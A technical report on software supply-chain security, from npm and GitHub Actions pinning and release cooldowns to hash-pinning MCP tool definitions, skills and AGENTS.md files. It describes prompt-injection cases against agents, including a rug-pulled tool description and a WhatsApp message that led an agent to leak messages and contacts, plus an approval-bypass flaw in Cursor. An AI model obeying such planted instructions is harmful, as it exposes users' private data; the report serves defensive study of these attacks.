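Workflows that named a full commit hash kept running the old code. Wiz's *GitHub Action tj-actions/changed-files supply chain attack* notes one exception, for users who updated their pin to the malicious commit during the attack. Someone who replaced the tag then with the hash it pointed to would have pinned the malicious code.

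*An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) examined 382 workflows and found that only 6.3% pinned at least one component to a commit, while 93.7% referred to at least one by tag. GitHub's documentation recommends pinning to the full commit hash and checking that the commit belongs to the component's repository, not a fork.

### event-stream and malicious new releases

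A hash would have helped much less with event-stream, a popular npm package. According to AgentScout's *Supply Chain Security Crisis* (2026), the package passed to a new maintainer in 2018, and a malicious version followed. The malicious code arrived as an ordinary new release, so the new maintainer didn't have to alter an old version as the tj-actions attacker had.

Projects whose lockfiles held an earlier release of event-stream were safe for as long as they stayed on it. Those that updated, or installed the package for the first time, recorded the malicious release and its hash in their lockfiles. Every later install from those lockfiles passed the hash check because the malicious files matched the recorded hash, and colleagues who joined the project received the same version. According to eranation, a commenter on Hacker News, the release stayed up for more than two months.

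The tj-actions attack is comparable to a rug pull in an agent's tools, where the content changes but the name stays the same. A content pin catches this kind of change. In an attack like event-stream, a pin only delays the harm until someone accepts the malicious update, so stopping it depends on how carefully people review new versions before locking them.

### "Pinning Is Futile"

He and colleagues studied how much a project gains by replacing version ranges with exact versions. For 10,000 npm packages and 10,000 GitHub projects, they reconstructed what npm would have installed at five dates between September 2022 and September 2023, first with the original version specifications and then with every direct dependency set to an exact version. To measure exposure to malicious updates, they counted the floating dependencies in everything npm would have installed.

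Pinning exact versions only reduced the average number of floating dependencies per project from 432 to 428. Meanwhile, the average number of dependencies with known vulnerabilities rose from 2.13 to 2.70, and the number of outdated direct dependencies rose from about 6 to about 9.

The effect depended on the project's size. Let $M$ be the number of floating dependencies and $s$ the total number of packages that npm installs. In the fitted model, pinning the direct dependencies changes $\ln(M+1)$ by

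$$-0.519 + 0.084 \ln s.$$

This works out to about 17% fewer floating dependencies for a project with 50 packages and about 13% more for one with 2,000. According to the paper, the break-even point is 498 packages, and 26% of the GitHub projects were at least that large.

The result is disappointing partly because a project chooses the versions of only its direct dependencies. Those dependencies bring in many more packages, whose versions can usually still change.

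The increase in large projects comes from how npm handles conflicts. Suppose a project and one of its dependencies both need a package called `parser`. If both accept a range of versions, npm can usually find one that satisfies both. If the project requires exactly 1.2.0 and the dependency needs at least 1.3, npm installs both versions, and each can bring in floating dependencies of its own. Most other package managers allow only one version of each package, so He and colleagues expect pinning there to be of little use but not harmful, and conflicts to be harder to resolve.

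The study counts opportunities for an attack rather than actual attacks. It treats every floating dependency as equally likely to turn malicious and assumes nobody updates a pinned dependency all year. A team that updates every month would have fewer vulnerable packages than the simulation suggests.

The title also sounds broader than the advice. He and colleagues found it futile to pin only the direct dependencies and let the indirect ones change. They recommend that application developers commit a lockfile, which freezes both; 44% of the GitHub projects in their sample did. But npm ignores the lockfiles of the packages it installs, so a package's author can't pass a reviewed set of versions on to its users. Developers also find lockfiles hard to edit by hand, and whenever they generate a new one, the version ranges let in new releases again.

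For this reason, the paper also tests how well a few maintainers could protect everyone else. It simulates attacks on a network of 1.57 million npm packages, in which the attacker chooses at random among the 1,000 packages whose compromise would do the most damage. With no defense, an attack reaches 1.93% of all npm downloads on average. The simulated defenders pin their dependencies, review each update and adopt it as soon as they find it harmless.

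| Defended packages | Reduction in risk if they pin direct dependencies | Reduction if they can also pin indirect ones for their users |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12% | 51% |
| 100 | 30% | 76% |

The scenario in the last column is possible only if npm lets packages publish their lockfiles, which He and colleagues propose. They also want foundations and companies to pay for the reviews. The numbers are optimistic because the simulated maintainers recognize every malicious update immediately. Still, the simulation suggests that careful reviews at a hundred well-chosen packages could protect npm's users better than asking every project to pin its direct dependencies.

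### Security fixes that arrive late

Pinning blocks good updates as well as bad ones. If version 1.2.1 fixes a security hole in 1.2.0, a project that accepts a range of versions gets the fix at its next fresh install, but a project that pinned 1.2.0 stays vulnerable until someone changes the pin. The simulated rise in vulnerable dependencies came from pinning only direct dependencies. A lockfile that nobody updates would presumably be worse, since it also holds back fixes to indirect dependencies.

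Many teams therefore use a bot such as GitHub's Dependabot, which proposes an update to the project when a dependency has a new release. A person can review the proposal before accepting it, but some projects accept proposals automatically. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 study in which 56% of the update schedules were daily and other programs automatically merged about 8% of Dependabot's proposals. A pin offers little protection against a malicious new release if a program updates it automatically every day.

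### Waiting before adopting a release

A waiting period, or cooldown, is a compromise between updating immediately and not updating. The package manager or bot ignores a release until it has been public for a minimum time, in the hope that someone will discover any malicious code before then.

The bot Renovate introduced a waiting period in 2019 because npm packages could be withdrawn within 72 hours of publication, which would break projects that had already adopted the release. The security argument became popular later. In *We should all be using dependency cooldowns*, Willison (2025) repeated William Woodruff's argument from that November that most attacks of this kind are noticed within a few hours. Dependabot had offered a waiting period since July 2025, but few projects used it at first. Among 1,462 popular repositories with a working Dependabot configuration, Tanaka and colleagues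 found that 135 had adopted one by the end of April 2026. Seven days was the most common choice.

In July 2026, GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026) announced a new default wait of three days for routine updates. Updates that fix known vulnerabilities still arrive immediately, which avoids much of the delay to security fixes that a pin can cause. The package manager pnpm now waits one day by default, but it accepts a newer release if no older one meets the version requirement.

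Recent attacks on popular packages support waiting briefly before installing new versions. The malicious versions of chalk, debug and other npm packages that an attacker published in September 2025 were online for about two hours, according to GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*. An attacker compromised axios, a widely used package, in March 2026, and the malicious versions were discovered after about three hours, according to Datadog Security Labs.

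*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructs 12 attacks from 2018 to 2026 in which someone used stolen credentials to publish malicious releases. The 41 releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A strictly enforced one-day wait before installing new releases would have kept out 36 of them, and a seven-day wait 40. Three days should have worked as well as seven, because no release with a known removal time stayed online longer than two and a half days.

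These attacks were well documented, and most were on packages that many people watch. He et al. quote a much longer average of 209 days, from a 2020 study of malicious packages. Santos-Grueiro's figure better reflects what happens today when someone hijacks a famous package, but it may be far too low for an obscure one. Neither figure includes undiscovered attacks.

Waiting a week would not have helped with event-stream, which went unnoticed for much longer. It also would not have protected workflows that referred to tj-actions by tag, because the attacker changed old versions. Python's package registry has closed a similar gap by refusing new files for releases more than 14 days old. Datadog Security Labs expects that, as waiting becomes common, attackers may keep their code inactive until the wait is over.

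A more basic objection is that waiting works only if someone else installs the new version sooner. Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* calls it a bet that another person will find the malware in time. Sonatype has an interest in the argument because it sells tools for vetting packages, but people without such an interest share the worry. Willison (2026), who calls waiting probably the best defense available, describes it as hoping that "someone else" will spot the attack. In a Hacker News thread started by eranation, one commenter argued that if everybody waited ten days, the trouble would start ten days later. Another replied that automated scanners, which inspect new packages as they appear, seem to find most malicious versions, and that people who update immediately rarely read the code anyway.

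The reply is convincing for malware that a scanner can recognize without installing it in a real project, but not all malware is caught that way. Sharma's company, StepSecurity, discovered the tj-actions attack because it monitors the network traffic of its customers' workflows and noticed a connection to an unexpected address. The connection appeared only because those workflows had run the malicious code. If everyone waited, such discoveries would come later or depend on researchers who deliberately run new releases in isolation. Waiting therefore makes most sense where someone is paid to examine new releases during the wait, which is more likely for a package with millions of users than for one with fifty.

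## Pinning the tool definitions an agent reads

Software dependencies usually change when someone installs or updates them, so a team can stay on an old release while others examine the new one. Users have less control over tool definitions. The operator of an MCP server can rewrite a definition at any time, and a client receives the new text the next time it fetches the list. The standard fields include no version number. If the server runs on the operator's machines, the user can't keep the old version, so refusing a change usually means giving up the tool.

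### From the server to the model

A client gets the definitions by sending the server a `tools/list` request, with the user's credentials if the server requires them. It converts the reply into the format the model's provider accepts and puts it into the context, along with the definitions from every other server it uses.

The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that applications show users which tools the model can see and let a person refuse any call. But the model has already read the tool descriptions by the time it writes a call. All the descriptions share one context, so a malicious description can also affect how the model uses tools from other servers. The client therefore has to check its pins before it puts the definitions into the context.

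### The WhatsApp demonstration

In April 2025 Invariant Labs, a company that sells security software for agents, demonstrated a rug pull against an agent that could read and send WhatsApp messages. In the attack, which *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) describes, the agent used a trusted server for WhatsApp and a second server that the researchers controlled. The second server offered one harmless tool, and the user approved it. The server later changed the tool's description, and the agent leaked the user's message history through WhatsApp.

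The agent never called the hostile tool, so requiring users to confirm calls to it would not have helped. The user did have to confirm the outgoing WhatsApp message, but the dialog looked harmless to anyone who didn't inspect it closely. Isolating the hostile server from the rest of the computer would not have helped either, because the attack only needed the tool's description to be in the model's context.

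The post gives no success rate and describes the agents of early 2025, so it shows only that the attack was possible. But the weakness in the clients didn't depend on the model. Some clients showed a tool's description when the user first approved the tool but didn't notify the user when the description changed. A client that had pinned the definition could have blocked the new text before the model read it.

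In a second experiment, the researchers did not need their own server. They sent the user a WhatsApp message, and the agent leaked the user's contacts after reading it. Pinning the tool definitions would not have detected this attack, because the hostile text arrived in a tool's result and the definitions stayed the same.

Four days after the first post, the company released a scanner that pins tools. Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025) explains that the scanner connects to the servers in a user's configuration, stores a hash of each tool and reports later changes. It also searches the tools' descriptions for hostile instructions, partly by sending the descriptions to the company. But it ran only when the user started it, so an agent could read a changed definition between scans. The scanner has since changed owners, and Rubinlake's *Agent Scan* notes that the old package now installs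 a scanner from the security company Snyk.

Some smaller tools close this gap by checking definitions while the agent is in use. mcpseal writes the hashes to a file that a team can store with its code, like a package lockfile. It then starts the user's servers through a program that blocks changed tools. Aperion Shield's *MCP supply-chain protection* describes a similar check that pins every tool at first contact and compares each later tool list with the pins.

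When a tool changes, a client has to keep the new description out of the context as well as block calls to the tool. Otherwise, an attack like the one on WhatsApp would still work.

### When approval followed only the name

A vulnerability in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, shows the problem with recording a user's approval but not the content they approved. A Cursor project can include a configuration file with an entry for each MCP server, giving its name and the command that starts it on the user's computer. Cursor asked the user to approve an entry when it first appeared.

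Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, found that Cursor tied this approval to the entry's name alone. If someone later replaced the command, Cursor ran the new one without asking. Anyone who could edit a shared project could therefore run any command on a colleague's computer each time the colleague opened the project. Unlike the WhatsApp attack, this one didn't require the model to follow any hostile text.

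The three researchers, who work for the security company Check Point, reported the problem on July 16, 2025, and Cursor released a fix in version 1.3 on July 29. The release notes didn't mention the flaw. Charikov and his colleagues tested the new version and found that any change to an entry, even an added space, triggered a new request for approval. The CVE Program's public vulnerability record, *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025), lists the severity as 7.2 out of 10. A CISA assessment in the same record, dated August 4, lists no exploitation.

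The file in this case configured a server and contained no tool definitions, but a client that identifies approved tools only by name would have the same flaw.

### Binding the server, the tool and the definition

A sound pin ties together the server's identity $s$, the tool's name $n$ and its full definition $d$. With the hash function $H$ and the canonical form $c$, the client stores

$$P(s, n) = H(c(d))$$

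when the user approves the tool. A later definition has to match the pin for the same server and the same tool name.

The rule also covers tools that a server adds later. If the weather server adds a second tool, the client has no pin for it, even though the user has used the server for months. The client should treat the tool as a first contact and withhold its description from the model until someone approves it.

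The client has to get a server's identity from a source that the server doesn't control. A server can include a name in its replies, but *mcp_types*, a reference page for the Model Context Protocol's official Python software, describes this name as "self-reported and unverified" and rules out using it for security. The client can instead use its own configuration, which contains the web address of a remote server or the launch command for a local one.

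Whether a client files its pins under a server's stated name or its launch command matters when a false server copies a real one. *hardened-mcp-server*, a personal learning exercise by the developer jkelly-dev1, tested this case using the official Python software and the July 2026 version of the protocol. The test set up a second server that gave the first one's name and offered an identical definition of an approved tool. When the client filed its pins under the stated name, the impostor's tool matched the existing pin and inherited the approval. When the client filed them under the launch command, it had no pin for the impostor and treated the tool as new. Hashing the definitions could not distinguish the two tools, because the definitions were identical byte for byte.

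A web address is better evidence than a stated name because the TLS certificate system checks who controls the address. A launch command identifies only what the user asked the computer to run. If the command fetches the newest release of a package, the user also needs to pin the package.

### Which fields to hash

Approval dialogs often show users only part of what they approve. If a dialog shows only a tool's name and description, a developer might reasonably hash just those two fields. The project by jkelly-dev1 measures how much such a pin would miss.

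The test used eight hostile changes that a pin should catch and three harmless ones it should ignore. It compared 20 policies, combining four choices of fields with five methods of canonicalization. The simplest method leaves the data as it arrived. Another sorts the fields into a fixed order. A third also resolves references within the input schema. For example, a schema can describe a location once and refer to that description elsewhere, or repeat the description in each place. Both versions accept the same inputs but have different bytes. The other two also standardize the text, for instance by removing extra spaces and replacing variant forms of a character with one standard form.

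These are the results for some of the policies:

| What the client hashes | Canonicalization | Hostile changes caught, of 8 | False alarms, of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | Any of the five | 0 | 0 |
| Name and description | None | 2 | 2 |
| Name and description | Sort fields, standardize text | 1 | 0 |
| All standard fields | Sort fields, resolve references | 6 | 1 |
| Whole object as received | None | 7 | 3 |
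| Whole object as received | Sort fields | 7 | 2 |
| Whole object as received | Sort fields, resolve references | 7 | 1 |
| Whole object as received | Sort fields, resolve references, standardize text | 6 | 0 |

The policy in the third row is the dangerous one because it catches only one change in eight and never raises a false alarm, so the people who run it would have little reason to suspect a problem.

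In this test, sorting the fields and resolving references removed false alarms without causing the client to miss any more hostile changes. Standardizing the text removed the last false alarm, but the client then missed one more hostile change. The model can still read differences that standardizing removes before hashing, so altered text can reach it under the old hash. Hashing the whole object without standardizing its text seems the best choice, even if the client occasionally raises an alarm over spacing. Cursor's fix is stricter still and treats even an added space as a change.

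None of the 20 policies caught the eighth change, which altered a document that the definition referred to. A hash of the definition covers the reference but not the document. A client can refuse definitions that depend on outside documents, or it can fetch those documents and pin them too.

The counts are not detection rates for real attacks. One person chose both the changes and the policies, and five of the changes were in fields that the name-and-description policy ignores by design. The test did not measure how often attackers would use those fields. The canonicalization finding is more useful because it shows that some kinds of cleanup are harmless while others hide changes.

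The project also tested whether such changes affect a model's behavior. It made 120 calls, half to Claude Opus 5 and half to GPT-5.6 Terra, and compared five altered definitions with the originals in six trials each. Most of the changes had no measurable effect on either model. With one altered input schema, however, Claude Opus 5 refused to proceed in all six trials. GPT-5.6 Terra called the tool all six times and sent an argument that the approved schema didn't contain, although it didn't fill in the field that the test measured. Six trials on one task is a very small sample, but the results suggest that developers shouldn't count on every model to reject a bad definition, whereas a pin check gives the same result whichever model the agent uses.

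The effects are weak partly because many fields may never reach the model. According to jkelly-dev1, Anthropic's API accepts only a tool's name, description and input schema, and returns an error if the client sends anything else. OpenAI's API accepts unknown fields without indicating whether the model will see them. The client's developer therefore decides whether to drop fields such as the display title or copy them into the description.

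mcpseal and Aperion Shield hash the name, description and input schema, which covers everything that a client can pass to Claude without rewriting it. The project didn't test this combination, so its figures don't show how well these two tools would do. The combination leaves out fields that only the client or the user sees, such as the display title and the notes on a tool's behavior. Those notes can influence whether a client asks for confirmation, and the specification tells clients not to trust them unless they trust the server.

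The hash should cover everything the client shows to the user, passes to the model or acts on. The simplest way to ensure this is to hash the whole object, but the official Python software discards fields it doesn't recognize before it gives the definition to the client. If the client hashes the result, the hash doesn't cover those fields. This is harmless if the client uses only that result, but a client that passes the original message to another program has to hash the original.

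### Signed and versioned definitions

A local pin can reveal that a definition changed, but not who wrote it or whether the provider intended the change. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface to add both. The provider signs each definition with a version number and a list of the permissions the tool needs, and any change requires a new version and signature.

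When the client receives a definition, it first verifies the signature with the provider's public key. If the signature is valid and the client has no record of the tool, it asks the user for approval. If it has a record, it compares the version numbers:

- For a newer version, the client asks the user to approve the update.
- For the same version with a different hash, it logs possible tampering and asks again.
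- For an older version, it logs a warning, and the client's own policy determines whether to accept the tool.

The signature helps at first contact, where a local pin can't. Suppose a hostile server copies a well-known company's tool, including its description and the company's name. The copy looks genuine to the user, but the server can't produce the company's signature. This protection requires the client to have the company's real public key. Bhatt and colleagues suggest shipping keys with the application, keeping them in a trusted registry or using a certificate system. If the client accepted whatever key the server presented, it would again be relying on trust on first use.

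Version numbers help whoever has to respond to an alarm. In March 2023, GitHub's users had to find out for themselves whether the company had really changed its key. A signed new version would be good evidence that an update came from the provider, or from someone with the provider's key, but not that the update was safe.

ETDI also lets a provider include a hash of the interface between the tool and the programs behind it, so that changing the interface requires a new version. This narrows a gap in ordinary pins, but a provider can still change what the programs do without changing the interface.

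Bhatt and colleagues link to demonstration code but report no measurements. They acknowledge that the scheme would need wide adoption and that repeated approval requests could annoy users. The second problem may be serious, since even correcting a spelling mistake would require a new version and another approval request.

In *MCPS*, Raza Sharif (2026) proposes signing MCP messages as well as tool definitions. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many internet standards. No IETF group had adopted it when Sharif submitted it in March 2026, and it was due to expire on September 14.

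Sharif's draft combines tool signatures with a local pin like the one described above, based on trust on first use. If the hash later changes, the client by default alerts the user at lower security levels and rejects the tool at higher ones. The signature can also include the web address where the author publishes the tool, so the client can detect when a different server offers a copy.

The draft specifies an existing standard for canonicalization, RFC 8785. A shared standard matters more for signatures than for local pins, because a local pin only needs to give consistent results in one program, while a signature has to work between programs in different languages, which may write the same data differently. JavaScript, for example, writes the number 1.0 as 1, while Python keeps the decimal. Without a common rule, a valid signature could fail verification on the user's computer.

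According to the draft's summary, the signature covers the full tool object, but under the detailed instructions it covers only the name, description, input schema and author's address. Someone could therefore change the display title or the output schema without invalidating the signature or changing the hash.

The draft has no section on testing. It also relies on an opening exchange between client and server that the July 2026 revision of MCP removed, so it would need changes to work with the current protocol.

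### The digest-pinning proposal

SEP-1766 is a more modest proposal, made through MCP's own process for changing the specification. According to MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026), it would require servers to publish a SHA-256 hash for every tool. MCP Hangar, which makes software for managing MCP servers, decided to implement the proposal early, partly in the hope of becoming the standard product, so it is not neutral.

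A client can already compute such a hash itself, and it would have to keep doing so, because a server that changes a definition can publish a new hash along with it. A standard hash would give all clients the same value for the same definition. A company's security team could then examine a tool once and give every employee's client a list of approved hashes. Different clients could also compare what they had received, which is hard if each one hashes different fields.

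Such comparisons could eventually support a shared record like Go's checksum database, though SEP-1766 as MCP Hangar describes it doesn't include one. The record would have to list tools individually, because MCP lets a server offer different tools to users with different permissions.

MCP Hangar requires an administrator to approve every hash. The project rejected pinning each hash automatically when it first appeared because of the security risk. Each organization can choose whether a mismatch leads to a log entry, a warning or a block. An administrator who reads a definition carefully is more likely to catch a hostile first copy than a client that accepts it automatically, but MCP Hangar reports no test results to show how much more likely.

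Approved hashes can also improve an organization's records. *PLAN — P56b Tool Definition Digest Binding* (2026), a design document from another project, attaches a hash of the reviewed definition to each decision to allow a tool, deny it or ask for approval. Investigators could later tell which definition each decision concerned.

SEP-1766 was still open on May 1, 2026, and had not become part of the specification. The Model Context Protocol's index of final and accepted proposals did not list it in late November.

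### What the July 2026 revision changed

The core protocol still leaves pinning to clients. The July 28, 2026 revision was the largest since MCP's launch, according to Model Context Protocol's *2026-07-28 release candidate* (2026), but the protocol's changelog lists no digest or signature for tool definitions.

Some of the changes do make pinning easier. Servers should now return their tools in the same order each time, which prevents false alarms in clients that hash the whole list. This is only a recommendation, so a careful client would still sort the tools or hash each one separately. Servers also must no longer vary the list by connection, so if a client uses the same credentials and receives a different list, it can conclude that the server changed something.

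The revision also requires servers to state how long a client may reuse a list before fetching it again. The field is called `ttlMs` and gives the time in milliseconds. Model Context Protocol's *TTL for List Results*, the proposal behind the field, defines a list as fresh at time $t$ while

$$t < t_{\text{received}} + \text{ttlMs}.$$

The weather server in the specification's example sets a lifetime of 300,000 milliseconds, or five minutes. After that, the client should fetch a new list when it next needs one. McCaffrey explains in the proposal that the main purpose is to let clients keep lists without relying on servers to notify them of changes. According to the Model Context Protocol's documentation, the official Python software does this by default, returning the stored list for repeated requests within the lifetime without contacting the server.

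A pin can detect a change only after the client has fetched the new definition, so the server effectively decides how long the change can go unnoticed. jkelly-dev1 simulated a server that changed a definition immediately after the client's first check. The client then made 12 calls, 30 seconds apart, while the server advertised a lifetime of five minutes. (The test checked the definitions but didn't run the tool.)

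| Client's rule | Lists fetched | Calls before the client noticed the change | Time until it noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the server's lifetime | 2 | 9 | 300 seconds |
| Reuse a list for at most 60 seconds | 6 | 1 | 60 seconds |
| Fetch a new list for every call | 12 | 0 | 30 seconds |

The second column of results leaves out the first call, when the definition was still the approved one.

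The delay from a long lifetime doesn't help an attack like the one on WhatsApp. While the client reuses the old list, the model reads the old, approved description. A hostile description can't enter the context until the client fetches it, and a client that checks every new list will catch the change then.

The risk is that an operator who rewrites a definition may also have changed what the tool does on the server, and the agent keeps sending it data until the client fetches the list again. An early alarm could stop those calls, but a server that changes its behavior without changing the definition would trigger no alarm. A long cache lifetime also delays legitimate corrections, such as when an operator removes hostile text that an intruder added.

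The Python software limits the lifetime to 24 hours, according to jkelly-dev1. A client can set a shorter limit because the protocol treats the server's figure as a hint. In the simulation, a one-minute limit reduced unnoticed calls from nine to one and required four more requests. Fetching the list before every call eliminated unnoticed calls, but jkelly-dev1 considers this reasonable for four tools, not four hundred.

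## Pinning skills and instruction files

When an MCP server changes a tool definition, the user can usually only accept the change or stop using the tool. A skill is normally a folder on the user's own computer, so the user can keep using the old copy after the author publishes a new one.

Anthropic's *The Complete Guide to Building Skills for Claude* describes a skill as a folder of instructions that teaches the model to handle a particular task, so that users don't have to explain their preferences in every conversation. The main file, SKILL.md, begins with metadata called front matter, which gives the skill's name and description, followed by instructions in ordinary prose. The folder can also hold scripts, templates and reference documents. An agent typically keeps only the names and descriptions in its context and reads the rest when a task calls for it. By December 2025, the format's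 homepage already listed Cursor, GitHub and VS Code among the adopters (Willison, 2025).

AGENTS.md is simpler than a skill. It is a text file in a software project that contains instructions for coding agents on how to build and test the code and which conventions to follow. It comes with the project, so nobody has to install it separately, and the agent reads it when it starts work there.

### Why these files suit pinning

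Skills and AGENTS.md files stay on disk between tasks, and agents reuse them, so a client can hash each file when someone approves it and check the hash before each use.

The agent is also supposed to obey skills and instruction files, so a filter that looks for instructions in them doesn't help. The client can instead use a pin to check whether the instructions are the ones somebody approved.

A skill's front matter is as important as its instructions. It can include an experimental field, `allowed-tools`, which lists tools that the skill may use, such as Git commands. Editing this field could widen what an agent does even if the instructions stay the same.

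Git hashes every commit, but an agent can still read a new version of AGENTS.md after the developer downloads a colleague's changes. Cursor had a similar weakness when it ran edited server commands from a shared project under an old approval. A client that pins AGENTS.md would compare the file with the approved copy before the agent reads it, and would treat a new instruction file elsewhere in the project as a first contact.

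### A lockfile for skills

Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, proposes a lockfile for skills. It is part of SkillFortify, an open-source tool that also scans skills for malicious code and chooses compatible versions. One of his examples is a skill that formats data files:

| Field | Value for `json-formatter` | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Version | 1.2.0 | Fixes the release |
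| Hash | A SHA-256 hash | Reveals changes to the content |
| Capabilities | Read local files | Lists what the skill says it needs |
| Trust score | 0.72 | Gives the tool's estimate when it wrote the lockfile |
| Dependencies | `file-manager`, 2.0.0 or later | Names the other skills it needs |
| Analysis | Clean, no findings | Records the scan result |

The dependency specifies only a version range, but `file-manager` has its own entry, which fixes version 2.1.0 and its hash. The installer checks each skill against the hash in the lockfile, as a package manager would. A mismatch means the skill changed after the tool wrote the lockfile, or the lockfile is damaged.

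To catch the second problem, the lockfile ends with a hash over all the skill entries. This hash is good at catching accidents but weak against a deliberate edit, because it uses no secret key and anyone who can rewrite an entry can also recompute it. A team would still have to sign the lockfile or keep it somewhere that people review changes.

The trust score is an odd thing to put in a lockfile, because it can change when the skill doesn't. By default it combines four ratings between 0 and 1:

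$$T = 0.3\,T_p + 0.3\,T_b + 0.2\,T_c + 0.2\,T_h$$

Here $T_p$ rates what is known about the author, $T_b$ the scan result, $T_c$ the skill's use and reputation, and $T_h$ its security history. SkillFortify multiplies the total by the lowest score among the skill's dependencies and by a decay factor of $e^{-0.01t}$, where $t$ is the number of days since the last update.

Suppose a skill gets 0.5 for its author, 1 for the scan, 0.5 for reputation and 1 for its history. Its own score is 0.75. If its weakest dependency scores 0.6, the result is 0.45, which falls to about 0.23 after 69 days without an update. A lockfile written that day would contain a lower score and a different overall hash, even though none of the skill's files had changed. Someone comparing two lockfiles should therefore check the content hashes to see what changed. The score is also based on less information than the formula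 suggests, because the current software relies on what it can observe locally, and download counts and reviews would have to come from registries.

### What the paper proves and tests

Bhardwaj's theorem about the lockfile concerns the choice of versions. The resolver gives each version $v$ of each skill $s$ a variable $x_{s,v}$, which is true if that version is installed. If the version needs another skill $q$, the resolver adds the condition

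$$\neg x_{s,v} \lor \bigvee_{w} x_{q,w}$$

where $w$ runs over the acceptable versions of $q$. In words, either the first skill stays out or a suitable version of the second goes in. Further conditions allow at most one version of each skill, exclude conflicts, and rule out any version that needs more permissions than the user's policy allows. Bhardwaj proves that any solution satisfies all of these rules, and that if the solver finds none, no permitted installation exists.

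The proof assumes the listed dependencies and permissions are correct. It doesn't show that the chosen skills are harmless, and it doesn't strengthen the hash check, which still relies on SHA-256.

The test of the lockfile was also narrow. Bhardwaj generated a lockfile twice for each of ten configurations of 3 to 50 skills and got identical files each time. This consistency is useful because real changes would be hard to spot in a lockfile that changed on its own. But none of the paper's seven experiments altered a skill after locking it to see what the installer did.

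In a larger test, the scanner flagged 250 of 270 malicious skills and none of 270 harmless ones. A program generated all 540 skills for the benchmark. The scanner's formal guarantee covers code, commands and configuration, but not what a model might do after reading the prose. This is a large omission because the files are mostly prose. The hash covers the whole file, so it also detects changes to the prose.

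### What a hash of SKILL.md leaves out

The lockfile has one hash per skill, which the schema describes as the hash of "the skill file". If a client therefore hashes only SKILL.md, someone can change a script in the same folder and the check will still pass.

The repair is easy. A client can hash every file, sort the results by path and hash the list:

$$D = H\big((p_1, H(f_1)), \ldots, (p_k, H(f_k))\big)$$

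where $p_i$ is the path of file $f_i$. AgentLair, a vendor that signs skills, demonstrated a digest over a whole folder by adding one byte to a skill's README file. The signature still verified, because nobody had touched the signed statement, but the folder no longer matched the digest in it. A client that checked only the signature would have accepted the altered skill.

A digest of the folder still covers only the folder. Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Skills Are Not Islands*, measured how much lies outside. They downloaded 1,434,046 skills that were public on GitHub in June 2026 and built a tool to find what each one depends on, reading the prose and scripts as well as the metadata. They found that 36.6% of the skills depended directly on something else: 8.9% on other skills, 15.5% on software packages and 22.3% on external services such as MCP servers. (Some depended on more than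 one kind.)

Only 1.4% of the skills had a front matter field that could declare a dependency. A resolver like Bhardwaj's needs declared dependencies, so for most of these skills somebody would first have to work them out from the text. His resolver also stops with an error if dependencies form a cycle. Jia and colleagues found a cycle somewhere among the dependencies of 30.4% of the skills that had any. In one collection, 140 skills about Bitcoin refer to one another.

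The median skill had half as many indirect dependencies as direct ones, but at the 99th percentile the ratio was 130.5 to 1. The extreme case is `windows-95-web-designer`, which names three other skills and no packages, but reaches 1,754 packages through those skills. A reviewer who read its SKILL.md carefully and a client that pinned the file would both miss nearly all of these dependencies.

An individual package can also change while the skill's install command, and therefore the skill's hash, stays the same. The tool traced 3,413 skills to axios, the npm package that an attacker compromised in March 2026, and 3,345 of them reached it only through other dependencies. When Jia and colleagues inspected cases by hand, they found install commands that gave no version, so the agent would install whatever release it was offered that day.

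These figures count what a skill could bring in, including optional dependencies, so an agent doing one task may load far less. On 500 skills that two researchers had labeled by hand, 92% of the dependencies the tool reported were correct, and it found 98% of the real ones. It also did well on 100 skills with deeper chains, but only two of those went five levels deep, so the most extreme counts deserve more caution than the percentages.

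For an invented skill that prepares invoices, the coverage would look like this:

| What the agent loads | Does a hash of SKILL.md reveal a change? | What would |
|---|---|---|
| The instructions in SKILL.md | Yes | The same hash |
| A script in the skill's folder | No | A digest of the whole folder |
| Another skill that checks tax rates | No | That skill's own lockfile entry |
| A package that the script installs | No | A package lockfile |
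| Today's exchange rates from a website | No | No content pin, because they should change |

Jia and colleagues advise skill developers to keep a record like a lockfile, with the exact version, source repository and path of everything a skill reuses. They don't list a content hash, which the record would also need.

### Recognizing the same skill in different places

A client also has to match each pin to the right skill, and names are unreliable for this. Jia and colleagues found that 58.7% of skills shared a name with at least one other, and the content differed in nearly all of these collisions. A client that looked up pins by name alone would raise false alarms about different skills with the same name.

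Copying a skill can give it several hashes even if its instructions stay the same. People often share skills by copying the folder, and one user complained to the Claude Code community that this loses the original repository, path and version. The copy may also have an added README, different line endings or an extra line of front matter, any of which changes the hash. An approval or warning for one copy then doesn't carry over to the others. Jia and colleagues found copies of a known malicious skill still available in another account's repository.

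A content-based identifier addresses this by ignoring the skill's name and location. A program puts the content into a standard form and computes the identifier from that, so unchanged copies get the same identifier wherever they are. It is hard to decide which differences to ignore. Leaving out the README would match more copies, but an agent can still open and read it. Standardizing the text of tool definitions carried a similar risk. It seems safer to use an identifier that ignores some differences for finding copies and spreading warnings, and a strict digest of every byte for deciding whether to load a copy.

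### Skills served over MCP

An MCP server can now supply skills along with its tools, so the agent gets the instructions from whoever runs the service. The proposal for this, SEP-2640, defines an optional extension to the protocol. It became final on September 13, according to the Model Context Protocol working group that maintains the extension. Two pieces of documentation from 2026 are out of date and call it a draft: pkg.go.dev's *skills* (2026), which describes a Go package released on August 22, and the documentation of mcp-use, a toolkit for building MCP servers.

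A Model Context Protocol extension may not be stable even after its proposal is final. The protocol's *MCP Extensions* describes three stages (experimental, beta and stable) and normally requires a second proposal before an extension becomes stable. Until then, its maintainers can make changes that break existing software. Extensions are also off by default, and neither clients nor servers have to support them.

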